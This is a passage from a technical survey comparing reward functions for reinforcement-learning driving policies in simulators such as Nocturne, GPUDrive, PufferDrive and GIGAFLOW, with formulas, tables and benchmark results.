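Several recent projects have tested rewards by adding or removing terms, most with far less simulated driving than CaRL used. Some only fine-tuned a policy that could already drive, so they cannot reproduce the collapse seen with Roach's reward in CARLA.

Added terms often helped when the benchmark measured the same qualities. *CAR-VLA* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model for NAVSIM v2, a benchmark with a composite score much like nuPlan's. Reinforcement learning with the basic reward improved progress but worsened other criteria, and the total score fell by 1.3 points to 87.2. A geometry term raised the score to 89.7, and a term for the model's reasoning raised it to 90.3. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) used the benchmark's own components as rewards and favoured the full set of safety,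 progress and comfort. Part of such a gain comes from training on what the benchmark measures, as with the additive version of CaRL.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) tested whether adding a reward term is better than training longer with the old reward. All versions started from the same policy and trained for five more epochs. Adding a progress term that depends on safety raised the score from 88.74 to 88.84, but doubling the term's weight lowered it to slightly below 88.74. The 0.1-point gain is too small to show whether the added term is better than more training.

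In *DriveMLP* (2026), the mathematical form of a term mattered much more than the number of terms. Its reward converts a distance into a score with an exponential function and adds a term for speed. Removing the speed term lowered the Val14 score in replayed traffic from 90.4 to 87.4. Using the raw distance instead of the normalised one lowered it to 50.5.

*MindDrive* (2025) supports using simple rewards. It fine-tuned a driving model in simulation using only a reward of −1 for certain failures, which raised the model's driving score (DS) by 2.19 points. The paper attributes the gain partly to large batches, because they put successful and failed drives in the same update.

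Distelzweig and colleagues made the only one of these comparisons at a larger scale than CaRL's. They trained PPO policies by self-play for 100 billion agent steps in PufferDrive, a very fast simulator. One reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Both policies caused few collisions when the self-play policy drove the other cars, so a composite reward does not necessarily fail at large scale. Both caused many more when the other cars followed a simple car-following rule, and the increase was greater with the composite reward.

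On Val14 with reactive traffic, a policy trained with the simpler reward scored 67.2, compared with CaRL's 90.6. It scored 39 for comfort and 63 for time to collision, where CaRL scored 89 and 92. With the CLS weights, these two shortfalls account for roughly 15 of the 23 points between the policies. The policies also differed in their simulator and training traffic, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But two of CaRL's soft penalties address comfort and time to collision, and the simpler reward has no term for either.

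## Goal, collision and off-road rewards in self-play on recorded traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues compared two rewards, the simpler of which belongs to a line of work that began with Nocturne in 2022 and continued with GPUDrive and PufferDrive. All three simulators train cars by self-play in scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads. Each simulated car begins where a human driver was at the start of the recording, and its goal is where that driver was at the end, at most nine seconds later.

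### Nocturne's guidance towards the goal

In Nocturne, a car receives 80 points for reaching its goal, which means being within 1 metre of the human driver's final position, within 1 m/s of the final speed and within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of the final heading. The simulator then removes the car. It also removes any car that hits another vehicle or a road edge. The reward has no separate penalty for collisions, so a car that collides loses only the reward it could still have earned.

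To train the agents in their published results, Vinitsky and colleagues added a second reward at every step:

$$r_t = 0.2\Big(1 - \frac{d_t}{d_0}\Big) + 0.2\Big(1 - \frac{|v_t - v_g|}{40}\Big) + 0.2\Big(1 - \frac{\Delta h_t}{2\pi}\Big)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal and $d_0$ the distance at the start, $v_t$ and $v_g$ are the current and target speeds in metres per second, and $\Delta h_t$ is the angle between the current and target headings. The three terms add up to at most 0.6 per step, or 48 over the 80 steps the policy drives, so a car that stops just short of its goal receives less reward than one that arrives.

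Early in training, though, these terms make standing still attractive, much as Roach's do. A car might start 60 metres from its goal, pointing the right way, with a target speed of 10 m/s. If it never moves, it earns 0.15 for speed and 0.20 for heading at each step, or 28 points in all. If it drives at 10 m/s, it earns about 110 points before discounting if it arrives, and about 9 if it crashes after two seconds. Driving is better only if the car reaches its goal in at least one attempt in five. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the dense reward affects which policy is best. They used it to get good agents, but the benchmark does not require it.

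Training ran for three billion steps and took about two days on one GPU. In 200 unseen scenes, 71.7% of the cars driven by the policy trained on 10,000 scenes reached their goals, 20.3% hit a vehicle or a road edge, and the remaining 8% ran out of time. When Vinitsky and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own movements, 4.9% of the cars collided, so errors in the recorded maps and vehicle outlines probably account for some of the policy's collisions. The policy did worse the more often a car's recorded path crossed the paths of others. Failures typically occurred where a car had to wait for another or merge.

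### One point for arriving

Kazemkhani and colleagues did not use the dense reward in GPUDrive. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing else, and only its position determines whether it has arrived. The simulator also offers collision penalties, but their experiments did not use them. Without these penalties, the reward discourages collisions only if a crash stops the car from reaching its goal, for instance because the simulator is set to end the car's episode after a crash.

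After 15 hours of training on one GPU, the agents reached 95% of their goals in the 1,000 scenes they had trained on. This result does not show how they would drive in other scenes. Kazemkhani and colleagues estimate that no policy could reach more than about 98% of the goals, because mislabelled road edges make some unreachable. They describe their agents as "extremely aggressive about reaching their goals", as one would expect when the reward has no other term.

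They also trained agents on the same ten scenes in Nocturne and GPUDrive, with the same PPO settings and conditions matched as closely as possible. The agents took about ten hours to reach a 95% success rate in Nocturne and less than three minutes in GPUDrive, because GPUDrive runs simulations faster.

### Adding penalties

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, wanted simulated drivers reliable enough to serve as traffic in tests of automated cars. They kept GPUDrive and its goals but added two penalties:

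$$r = 1.0 \cdot \text{goal} - 0.75 \cdot \text{collision} - 0.75 \cdot \text{off-road}$$

Each variable is 1 at a step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. A car reaches its goal when it comes within 2 metres, and the simulator then removes the car. After a collision, the episode continues and the car drives on, so it can collect further penalties.

This reward is a weighted sum, like Roach's, but it is simple in other respects. It has three terms, depends on outcomes rather than driving style, and is zero at nearly every step. Because the terms are added, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. A car that reaches its goal after one collision earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points before discounting, which is more than it would get for staying where it was.

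Discounting also encourages the car to take risks, as it would in CaRL without the near-miss penalty. For a car three seconds from its goal, waiting one second for a safer gap lowers the discounted value of the goal from 0.74 to 0.67. The collision penalty is 0.75, so going now is better if the crash risk is below about 9%.

The nine-second limit also encourages cars to hurry, since a car that waits too long loses the entire goal reward. The policy's inputs do not include the time left, so it can only learn to hurry in general, or when the goal is far away. Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst failures and found that cars collided and drove off the road more often in scenes with distant goals, where they tried to squeeze past others or through narrow lanes.

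### Results on unseen scenes

The policy is a small network with about 50,000 parameters and no memory. Its input covers other vehicles within 50 metres and up to 200 points that mark the road. Pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights are absent. Training took 24 hours on one GPU. After a billion steps, Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policy on 10,000 scenes not used in training. On average, 99.81% of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

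These figures include many cars that start right next to their goals and only have to stay there. Without them, 99.40% of the cars reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. Failures were spread thinly, so about 9% of the scenes contained at least one. Cornelisse and colleagues put the crash rate at roughly one every 30 minutes, which agrees with a collision rate of 0.5% in nine-second scenes, or one collision per 200 scenes. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about one crash per 15 km, compared with the one per 24,800 km they cite for human drivers in San Francisco.

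Cornelisse and colleagues trained the policy on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes to see how much variety it needs. With 10,000 or more, they found no significant difference between its performance on training scenes and on new ones. Performance was already close to the maximum at 10,000. This reward can therefore produce a policy that copes with new scenes of the same kind. The experiment varied only the number of scenes, so it does not show that another reward would need more.

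The result from Cornelisse and colleagues is further evidence that weighted sums can work with large mini-batches. They used mini-batches of 16,384 samples, as many as CaRL's large run in CARLA and 16 times the size at which Roach's reward failed. However, their run does not explain that failure. The listed settings imply about 122,000 updates at a constant learning rate, roughly three times as many as in the failed Roach run, so either too little noise or too few updates could have been the cause.

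### How a beginner can learn to freeze

The three-term reward can also teach a car to stay parked, a problem Cornelisse and colleagues discuss in an appendix. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so nearly all its feedback is negative. PPO then makes the actions that led to penalties less likely, including acceleration, and the car may learn to stay on the road by not moving.

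A car that reaches its goal in a fraction q of its episodes and averages n penalties per episode earns an average of q − 0.75n per episode before discounting. A car that stands still earns 0 unless another car hits it. With a success rate of 5%, driving is better only if the car averages fewer than one penalty per 15 episodes. An untrained policy is penalized far more often. Cornelisse and colleagues say that, in the setting where a crash removes the car, most cars last fewer than ten steps at the start of training.

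They recommend making sure the car also has enough successes early on by keeping its actions sufficiently random. For this purpose, PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours less predictable actions. But their own run used a coefficient of only 0.0001, a tenth of the value in Kazemkhani and colleagues' ten-scene test, so the bonus may not have been what kept the cars moving.

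GPUDrive can handle collisions in two other ways. It can remove a crashed car without a penalty, so that a crash earns 0, the same as standing still. An untrained agent then loses nothing by trying to drive. CaRL gets the same advantage by multiplying its reward terms. But the cars seldom survive long enough to reach the later parts of a scene, and constant restarts slow the simulator down. GPUDrive can also stop a crashed car where it is, which most closely resembles a real collision but leaves an obstacle for the other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues give no scores for these alternatives, so the effect of their choice on the final collision rate is unknown.

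### Why such a sparse reward can work here

The published results show that cars can learn from this reward in short scenes. They do not isolate the reason, so the explanations below are partly inference.

The goals are close and easy to reach by chance. Each is a point that a human driver reached within nine seconds, and some are only a little more than 2 metres away. The car also starts in a sensible place on the road. Fewer than 2% of goals in the training data require reversing or a U-turn, so a car that keeps moving forward will usually get nearer. Cornelisse and colleagues consider early successes inevitable on such small maps if the actions are random enough. They also found that the policy had come to rely on goals being ahead of the car. When they moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 53.5%, but 15 minutes of further training on those scenes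 brought it back to 100%.

Once a few cars have reached their goals, the critic can provide the guidance that the reward lacks. Cornelisse and colleagues use the same discount factor and λ as CaRL, so the point for reaching the goal directly reinforces only the last few seconds of driving. But the critic's input includes the goal's position relative to the car, so it can learn to predict a higher return for cars that are closer. Its contribution to a single-step advantage, γV(s′) − V(s), has the same form as the harmless shaping term that Ng and colleagues described, with the critic's prediction as the potential. The critic thus learns a substitute for the distance term that Nocturne's designers wrote by hand. In a nine-second scene, this prediction has to spread back over at most 90 steps, compared with a thousand or more on a one-kilometre route in CARLA.

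Large batches make rare successes useful. Cornelisse and colleagues collected 524,288 samples before each round of updates. A car's episode lasts at most 91 steps, so each batch held at least 5,700 attempts. Even if only one random attempt in a thousand succeeded, nearly every batch would contain several successes. A batch of 1,024 samples, as in the small CARLA runs, holds about 11 full attempts. At that rate, a success would appear only about once every 90 batches, and PPO might learn to stand still in the meantime.

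The automatic curriculum of self-play may help too, since the other cars become predictable enough for the learner to work out when to yield. Both cars in a collision get the penalty, so both learn to avoid collisions. But learning does not seem to depend on partners that improve. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also trained agents among cars that only replayed human recordings. These agents caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of tests with replayed traffic and in 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of themselves drove the other cars. Partners that learn therefore seem to matter more for coping with different traffic than for learning to reach a goal at all.

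### PufferDrive's reward and results

PufferDrive is the successor to GPUDrive, rebuilt for faster training. According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, a car by default gets +1 for reaching its goal and −1 each time it collides or leaves the road. There is also a comfort penalty of 0.0002 times the change in speed per second. The guide calls this a jerk penalty, although the formula measures acceleration. A car that accelerated or braked at the limit of 4 m/s² throughout a 91-step scene would lose about 0.07 points.

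When a car reaches its goal, PufferDrive's default setting puts it back at its starting point, removes the other cars it could hit, and gives 0.25 points for reaching the goal again. The success score ignores anything that happens after the first arrival. Another setting gives the car a new goal each time it arrives, which makes long drives possible. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* used PufferDrive to work towards reproducing GIGAFLOW's results.

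Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PufferDrive 2.0*, report near-perfect scores on 10,000 Waymo scenes after about 15 minutes on one GPU, where GPUDrive needed 24 hours. They also compare how long each simulator takes to reach 80% of goals. Multiplying that time by the training speed gives the approximate number of steps:

| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time to 80% of goals | Steps needed |
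|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | 48 hours | 350 million |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | 1.7 hours | 310 million |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | 4 minutes | 80 million |

GPUDrive trained agents faster than Nocturne almost entirely because it simulated faster. Its agents needed almost as many steps, even though its reward no longer included terms for distance, speed and heading. PufferDrive also cut the number of steps to about a quarter, which suggests that its training method had improved too.

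In their 2026 work on human-like driving, Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and left out the comfort penalty and every other shaping term. The paper is mainly about adding a little human driving data, but it includes a version trained for 20 billion steps by self-play alone. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 1.0% of these agents collided and 0.2% left the road when copies of the policy drove all the traffic. When the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving instead, 2.7% of the agents collided. The agents finished their drives in 38 steps on average, or under four seconds, often by driving very fast and swerving around others.

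### What changed besides the reward

Nocturne's agents collided in 20.3% of cases, and the 2025 agents in about 0.5%. Much else changed besides the simpler reward, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward alone.

| | Nocturne | GPUDrive | GPUDrive with penalties | PufferDrive, self-play alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Points for reaching the goal | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
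| Penalty for a collision or leaving the road | none | none | 0.75 | 1 |
| Terms for distance, speed and heading | yes | no | no | no |
| Arrival depends on | position, speed, heading | position | position | position |
| Scenes in the test | 200 unseen | 1,000 from training | 10,000 unseen | 10,000 unseen |
| Collisions (%) | 20.3, with road edges | not given | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Off road (%) | counted above | not given | 0.6 | 0.2 |

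The later tasks were easier than Nocturne's in at least two ways. Nocturne restricts the driver's view, whereas the 2025 agents see every vehicle within 50 metres. Nocturne's cars also have to reach their goals at the right speed and angle. However, the 2025 policy lacked the memory that Nocturne's policy had.

The later agents may not have had more experience. Both policies trained on 10,000 scenes. Vinitsky and colleagues report three billion steps, three times as many as the 2025 run, while the speed and training time in *PufferDrive 2.0* imply about 350 million. The simulators may count steps differently when several cars move at once.

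The collision rate, which had been falling, was about twice as high for the 2026 agents as for the 2025 agents, even though the 2026 agents trained for 20 times as many steps. But the 2026 agents shared the road with simulated pedestrians and cyclists and used a different set of actions to control their vehicles, so this comparison does not show that a larger penalty or longer training caused the increase.

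None of these projects trained otherwise identical agents with and without Nocturne's distance, speed and heading terms. Distelzweig and colleagues came closest with their comparison in PufferDrive, but the terms they added concern driving style and do not guide a car towards its goal. It is therefore still unknown whether such guidance speeds up learning, changes the final collision rate or makes no difference. PufferDrive's training runs take about 15 minutes, so researchers could test this quickly there by adding Nocturne's three terms to the sparse reward, one at a time, and repeating each run with several random seeds and mini-batch sizes.

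## GIGAFLOW: many reward terms with randomly drawn weights

GPUDrive's and PufferDrive's sparse rewards worked in scenes of about nine seconds, where every goal is close. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who presented GIGAFLOW at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, wanted cars that could drive across a town for minutes at a time. Their reward also gives points for reaching goals and penalises collisions, but it adds several terms for driving style, and each simulated driver gets its own randomly drawn weights.

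### The simulator and the training run

GIGAFLOW simulates 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with 1 to 150 road users, for a total of about 2.9 million road users at any moment. A single network chooses every road user's action. This setup simulates 4.4 billion steps an hour. A full run has a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds, which amounts to 9,500 years of driving and 1.6 billion km. It takes 1,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s and costs less than $8,000, based on the paper's estimate of under $5 per million km.

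GIGAFLOW stretches, shears and mirrors its eight CARLA maps to make 128 variants. Each road user gets a final goal and up to three waypoints. The first waypoint can be anywhere on the map, and each later one is normally 20 to 200 metres from the one before. In a fifth of the episodes, all the traffic lights are off. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. GIGAFLOW doesn't train on data from these drivers, but the other drivers have to cope with their behaviour.

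The same policy controls road users between 0.8 and 7 metres long, from the size of a pedestrian to the size of a van. The policy and the critic have 3 million parameters each, and both take nearby road edges, lanes, stop lines and road users as input. Each lane point in the input includes its driving distance to the next goal, which GIGAFLOW calculates with a shortest-path algorithm. These distances give the agent directions to the goal, although it receives the reward for a goal only on arrival.

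Most steps in such a run are routine, and the critic predicts their outcome almost exactly. GIGAFLOW discards every step whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages, which removes about 80% of the data. This raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In a shorter experiment, a version that kept all the data levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

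### The reward, term by term

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write the reward as a sum of nine terms. The lane term has two parts, so the table has ten rows. In the formulas, α is the weight, v is the speed in metres per second, θ is the angle between the car and its lane, and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. The car's distance from its preferred line is e, and that line lies b metres from the lane centre.

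| Term | Reward | Range in training | Value in the long self-play test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for coming within δ metres (for the final goal, also at less than 3 m/s) | δ: 2 to 12 | 10 |
| Collision | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Off road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Comfort | $-\alpha$ for each of three limits exceeded | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lane direction | $\alpha\,\Delta t\,[\min(\cos\theta, 0) + \beta \min(v\cos\theta, 0) + 0.0025(1 - 2\lvert\theta\rvert/\pi)]$ | α: 0.00025 to 0.025; β: 0 to 1 | 0.025; 1 |
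| Lane centre | $-\alpha\,\Delta t\,[e - 0.05\exp(0.5 - e)]$ | α: 0.00025 to 0.0075; b: −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.0038; 0 |
| Forward speed | $\alpha\,\Delta t \max(\cos\theta, 0)$ above 2.5 m/s | fixed at 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | $-\alpha\,\Delta t$ | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Red light | $-\alpha$ for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Time | $-\alpha\,\Delta t$ unless the car is stationary | fixed at 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

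The comfort limits are 3 m/s² for both forward and sideways acceleration, and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In the lane-centre term, the first e counts only while the car is within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The paper's main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed list covers only red lights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also notes conflicting claims on this point.

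GIGAFLOW's reward has more than twice as many terms as the four that Roach applies at every step, and it adds them up just as Roach does. Neither the number of terms nor the way they combine fits the label "minimalistic" that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the reward. The timing is mixed, because goals and infractions are occasional events while the lane, speed and comfort terms can apply at any step.

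It fits best in the sense that the reward specifies what to achieve more than how to drive. No rule-based planner calculates a target speed or decides how early to brake for a pedestrian. The comfort and lane terms describe a way of driving, but the lane terms are small. At the run's average speed of 5.3 m/s, a car covers 200 metres in about 38 seconds. In that time it earns about 0.09 points for forward speed and, with average weights, about 0.01 for perfect lane keeping, compared with 1 point for arriving. The comfort penalty is larger, since a car that exceeds one limit for six seconds at the average weight loses as many points as arriving earns.

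These sizes probably help to explain why GIGAFLOW's cars did not learn to park. Its mini-batches of 256,000 samples are 250 times as large as those with which Roach's reward failed. A car parked exactly on its preferred line earns at most 0.0007 points per second. The discount factor is 0.999 and a step lasts 0.3 seconds, so the horizon is 1,000 steps, or five minutes. A car that parks forever therefore earns at most 0.2 points, a fifth of the reward for reaching one goal.

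The long horizon also makes it practical to reward arrival on longer drives. The reward for reaching a goal one minute away keeps 82% of its value, whereas it would keep almost none under CaRL's discounting.

GIGAFLOW's run does not show whether Roach's run failed from too little noise or too few updates. GIGAFLOW's mini-batches are very large, but its listed settings still imply about 2.3 million updates after filtering, around 60 times as many as in Roach's failed run.

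### How one network learns many driving styles

GIGAFLOW draws a set of reward weights for each road user at the start of an episode and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The simulator uses these weights to calculate that road user's reward, and the network receives them as inputs along with the road user's speed and position. Other road users cannot see them, so a driver has to infer from a car's movements whether it is likely to give way.

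Suppose two cars are waiting at a light that will stay red for ten more seconds, and each expects 3 points from the goals beyond it. Waiting delays those points by 33 steps, which costs

$$3 \times (1 - 0.999^{33}) \approx 0.10$$

If we ignore the risk of a collision, a car with a red-light weight of 0.05 earns more reward by driving through a red light, while a car with a weight of 0.9 earns more by waiting. A network without the weights in its input would have to treat the two cars the same way. When the weights are included, PPO can reinforce driving through at low weights and waiting at high ones. After training on many such cases, the network can also respond sensibly to weights in between.

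At test time, the designers choose one set of reward weights without changing the network. For their long self-play test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car the values in the last column of the table, which include the highest penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. They report that lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights.

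They also examined which weights change behaviour the most. They drew 200 random settings, ran the policy in nuPlan scenes with each, and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the goal radius and the lane-centring weight. Comfort and the two lane-direction weights came next. With a high lane-centring weight, for example, the car stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have been faster. With a low lane-direction weight, it would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

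The collision weight was not among these six, although the paper says it produces drivers that range from very aggressive to very conservative. It may be absent because the method compares the paths the cars take and because few of the scenes force a car into a conflict. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about differences in risk-taking.

### What the random weights may contribute

With a fixed composite reward, the designer has to decide before training how much progress to give up for comfort, and a wrong guess means training again. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that the best driving style may lie within the ranges from which they draw the weights, so it can be looked for after training. They suggest adjusting the weights until the policy matches an ideal recorded driver. The experiment with 200 settings confirms that a single network can produce recognisably different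 styles, but not that it drives as well at a given setting as a network trained for that setting alone.

The second claimed benefit is varied traffic. Driving against traffic for ten seconds at 10 m/s lowers a driver's reward by about 2.75 points at the highest lane-direction weights and by only 0.0025 at the lowest, so a few drivers will do it to save time. The others don't know in advance whom they will meet. According to the paper, this makes the policy more robust because it has to handle other drivers' hidden goals and habits.

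The team addressed this claim with an ablation that compared the complete system with five reduced versions, using about 30% of the full computing budget for each run. One version had no reward conditioning, and another had no random reward weights. A bar chart shows each system's total error across nuPlan, Waymax and a CARLA benchmark, but the text does not discuss the two reward versions. None of the five versions removes an individual reward term, so it remains unknown which terms GIGAFLOW needs. For instance, the paper states that the forward-speed term accelerates early learning and helps avoid gridlock, but it publishes no comparison to support this.

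Random weights might also keep training from getting stuck in a local optimum such as parking, though the paper does not make this argument. Suppose a car early in training crashes once at 5 m/s for every goal it reaches. With a collision weight of 3, it loses 3.5 points per crash and would do better to park. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty is only 0.7 points, and the car still gains 0.3 by driving. About one road user in 36, or some 80,000 at any moment, has collision and off-road weights that are both below 0.5. These drivers have a reason to keep practising when more cautious ones would stop. Since all road users share one network, what these drivers learn about steering may help the cautious ones too.

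This resembles the growing collision penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested, except that GIGAFLOW trains with small and large penalties at the same time, and its designers pick a large one for testing. At the test values, GIGAFLOW's reward also passes the check by Knox and colleagues that CaRL's reward fails. Ignoring the small terms, a car that reaches two of its four goals and then crashes at 10 m/s ends with 2 − 4 = −2 points, which is worse than never setting off.

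The version with fixed weights could have tested this explanation if its penalties were high enough that a policy early in training would earn more reward by staying parked than by driving. The paper doesn't report those weights or describe that version's early training.

### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same policy on every benchmark without training it further on any of them. The CARLA results are Driving Scores (DS) from three runs on the older leaderboard. The team defined its own Waymax score as progress multiplied by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road.

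| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public testing routes (DS) | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes (DS) | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, longest6 (DS) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 with reactive traffic (CLS) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (%) | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The paper calls all these tests zero-shot, meaning the policy was not trained on the benchmarks. This holds most clearly for nuPlan and Waymax, whose roads come from real cities. In CARLA, the traffic and scripted hazards were new to the policy, but it had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps. The best earlier planner on CARLA was a hand-designed expert from 2023, which the team reran under the same conditions. On the longest6 routes, GIGAFLOW had fewer vehicle collisions than this expert (0.08 against 0.20) but left the road more often (0.24 against 0.00). The University of Tartu's policies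 were trained with similar random weights but did far worse on the same routes, so this kind of reward does not guarantee high scores.

The team reviewed the infractions and blamed most of them on the benchmarks. In CARLA, 33% were gridlocks caused by the simulated traffic, 20% involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road, and 16% came from imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights. In nuPlan, GIGAFLOW had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine involved faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two involved other vehicles that ran a light. The team made these judgements itself, but it published videos of the infractions so that others can check the judgements.

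The Waymax test covered 44,097 eight-second scenes. GIGAFLOW collided in 187 of them, and the team considered five of these collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. The goals came from the recordings, with the human driver's final position as a waypoint and two more goals further along the road. Jaeger and colleagues object that this can reveal which lane the human chose, so they left Waymax out of their tests. In nuPlan, the route consists of blocks of road, which do not reveal the lane.

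### Three million kilometres between incidents

In the long self-play test, the cars drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States.

The conditions were much easier than in training. Each world had 50 vehicles, all controlled by the same policy with the same cautious weights. The team removed random disturbances from the vehicles' movements, used CARLA's normal traffic lights and made sure that no vehicle started too close to another. For each vehicle, the policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three and received data on up to 40 others instead of 20. Its inputs also overstated vehicle size by 10 cm on each side as a safety margin. The result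 shows that the policy is extremely reliable among cautious copies of itself. Its crash rate is not comparable with that of human drivers, who have to deal with strangers, bad weather and things they fail to see.

GIGAFLOW was also tested on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated traffic with recordings of human driving and gives a realism score between 0 and 1. It scored 0.62 without training on any human driving. The recorded drivers score 0.72, the best model in the comparison 0.66, and a simulation in which nobody moves 0.50. GIGAFLOW came close to models trained on the recordings, but it scored less than 0.12 above the stationary simulation. *SPACeR* (2025), a later project on self-play, credits GIGAFLOW with showing that self-play scales, and names divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using it on real roads.

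### A thousand times as many samples as CaRL

Jaeger and colleagues admire GIGAFLOW's speed but call its learning remarkably inefficient. Their best nuPlan policy scored 93.1 on Val14 with reactive traffic after a billion samples, while GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 after a trillion. They suspect that the random weights contribute to this inefficiency, because the network has to learn many policies instead of one. They also object that somebody still has to tune the weights at test time to get a good planner. They designed CaRL's reward to avoid such trade-offs.

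The comparison does not support that answer, however, because the policy that scored 93.1 is the CaRL variant with the additive reward. CaRL's original reward reached 90.6 with half as many samples. The comparison does show that a composite reward with well-chosen fixed weights can come close to GIGAFLOW's score on far less data.

How much less depends on whether one counts steps, samples or simulated time. Each step of a GIGAFLOW world yields about 75 samples on average, one per road user, and is three times as long as a step in CaRL. The table gives approximate figures, calculated from the settings in both papers.

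| Quantity | GIGAFLOW | CaRL, additive version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples collected | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Samples left after filtering | 200 billion | 1 billion | 200 |
| Steps of the simulated worlds | 13 billion | 1 billion | 13 |
| Time that passed in those worlds | 126 years | 3 years | 40 |

Counting every car probably overstates GIGAFLOW's experience, and counting only the steps of the worlds understates it. By any of these measures, GIGAFLOW used far more data than CaRL, but Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that it did not use far more computing. At the 1,000 samples per second they mention for CaRL, a billion samples take 11.6 days, while GIGAFLOW's whole run took less than ten.

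The two policies also had to learn different things. CaRL trained on nuPlan's scenes with a reward matched to the test score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they never used nuPlan's training data. Their network had to learn to drive vehicles of many sizes in many styles, and then do so in unfamiliar cities. Nobody has tested CaRL in the same way, so we don't know how much training its method would need to match GIGAFLOW's breadth.

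Some of GIGAFLOW's extra training went into skills that nuPlan's test hardly measures. In one diagnostic scene, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway, and the cars have to merge. After a billion steps, they drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got through. At 10 billion steps, cars from the left lane sometimes got through, and at 100 billion all of them did reliably. A run planned for only a billion steps would probably have done better than GIGAFLOW did after a billion, because GIGAFLOW's learning rate falls gradually over the full trillion steps and was still near its maximum then.

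The objection about tuning is harder to answer, because the paper lists the weights for the long self-play test but not those for the three benchmarks, and it does not explain how the team chose them. If they tried several settings and kept the one with the best scores, the results would be slightly inflated. In GIGAFLOW's favour, trying another setting requires only another test run, whereas changing one of CaRL's penalty factors means training a new policy.

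The number of samples will matter more once policies have to learn from camera images, which take much longer to simulate and process. Jaeger and colleagues point out that indoor navigation systems already train on images at about 1,000 samples per second, which would be fast enough for CaRL's billion samples. At that rate, a trillion samples would take about 32 years. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect realistic sensor simulation to make each sample take much more computation, and propose spreading the work over more computers.

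## Traffic rules and human conventions that the reward leaves out

GIGAFLOW's cars learned to merge around an accident after 100 billion steps, although their reward has no term for merging. More training can teach this skill because a car that merges well reaches more goals. But the reward doesn't determine which car should give way. Suppose two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one on the main road and one on a side road. If both drive on, they collide and lose points. If either brakes, both get through, and their combined points are about the same. The law requires the car on the side road to wait, but self-play with a reward made of goals and collisions can settle on either habit. Cornelisse and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on human-like driving that several conventions can earn the same reward, and that copies of one policy may agree on a convention that human drivers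 do not share.

### A GIGAFLOW-style reward in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* checks which traffic rules a policy picks up through self-play. Laur Sisask and two colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each episode puts 32 road users, from bicycles to buses, in an area 200 metres square, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths.

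The reward has eight terms, most of them close copies of GIGAFLOW's, again with random weights. A car earns 0.25 points per waypoint. A collision at speed v deducts C(1 + 0.1v) points, where the weight C lies between 0 and 1, so a car that crashes at 10 m/s with the full weight loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. If C is 0, the same crash deducts nothing, whereas GIGAFLOW's formula would still deduct 1 point. The reward has no penalty at stop signs because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, and the team does not want its car to stop at a yield sign when nobody is coming.

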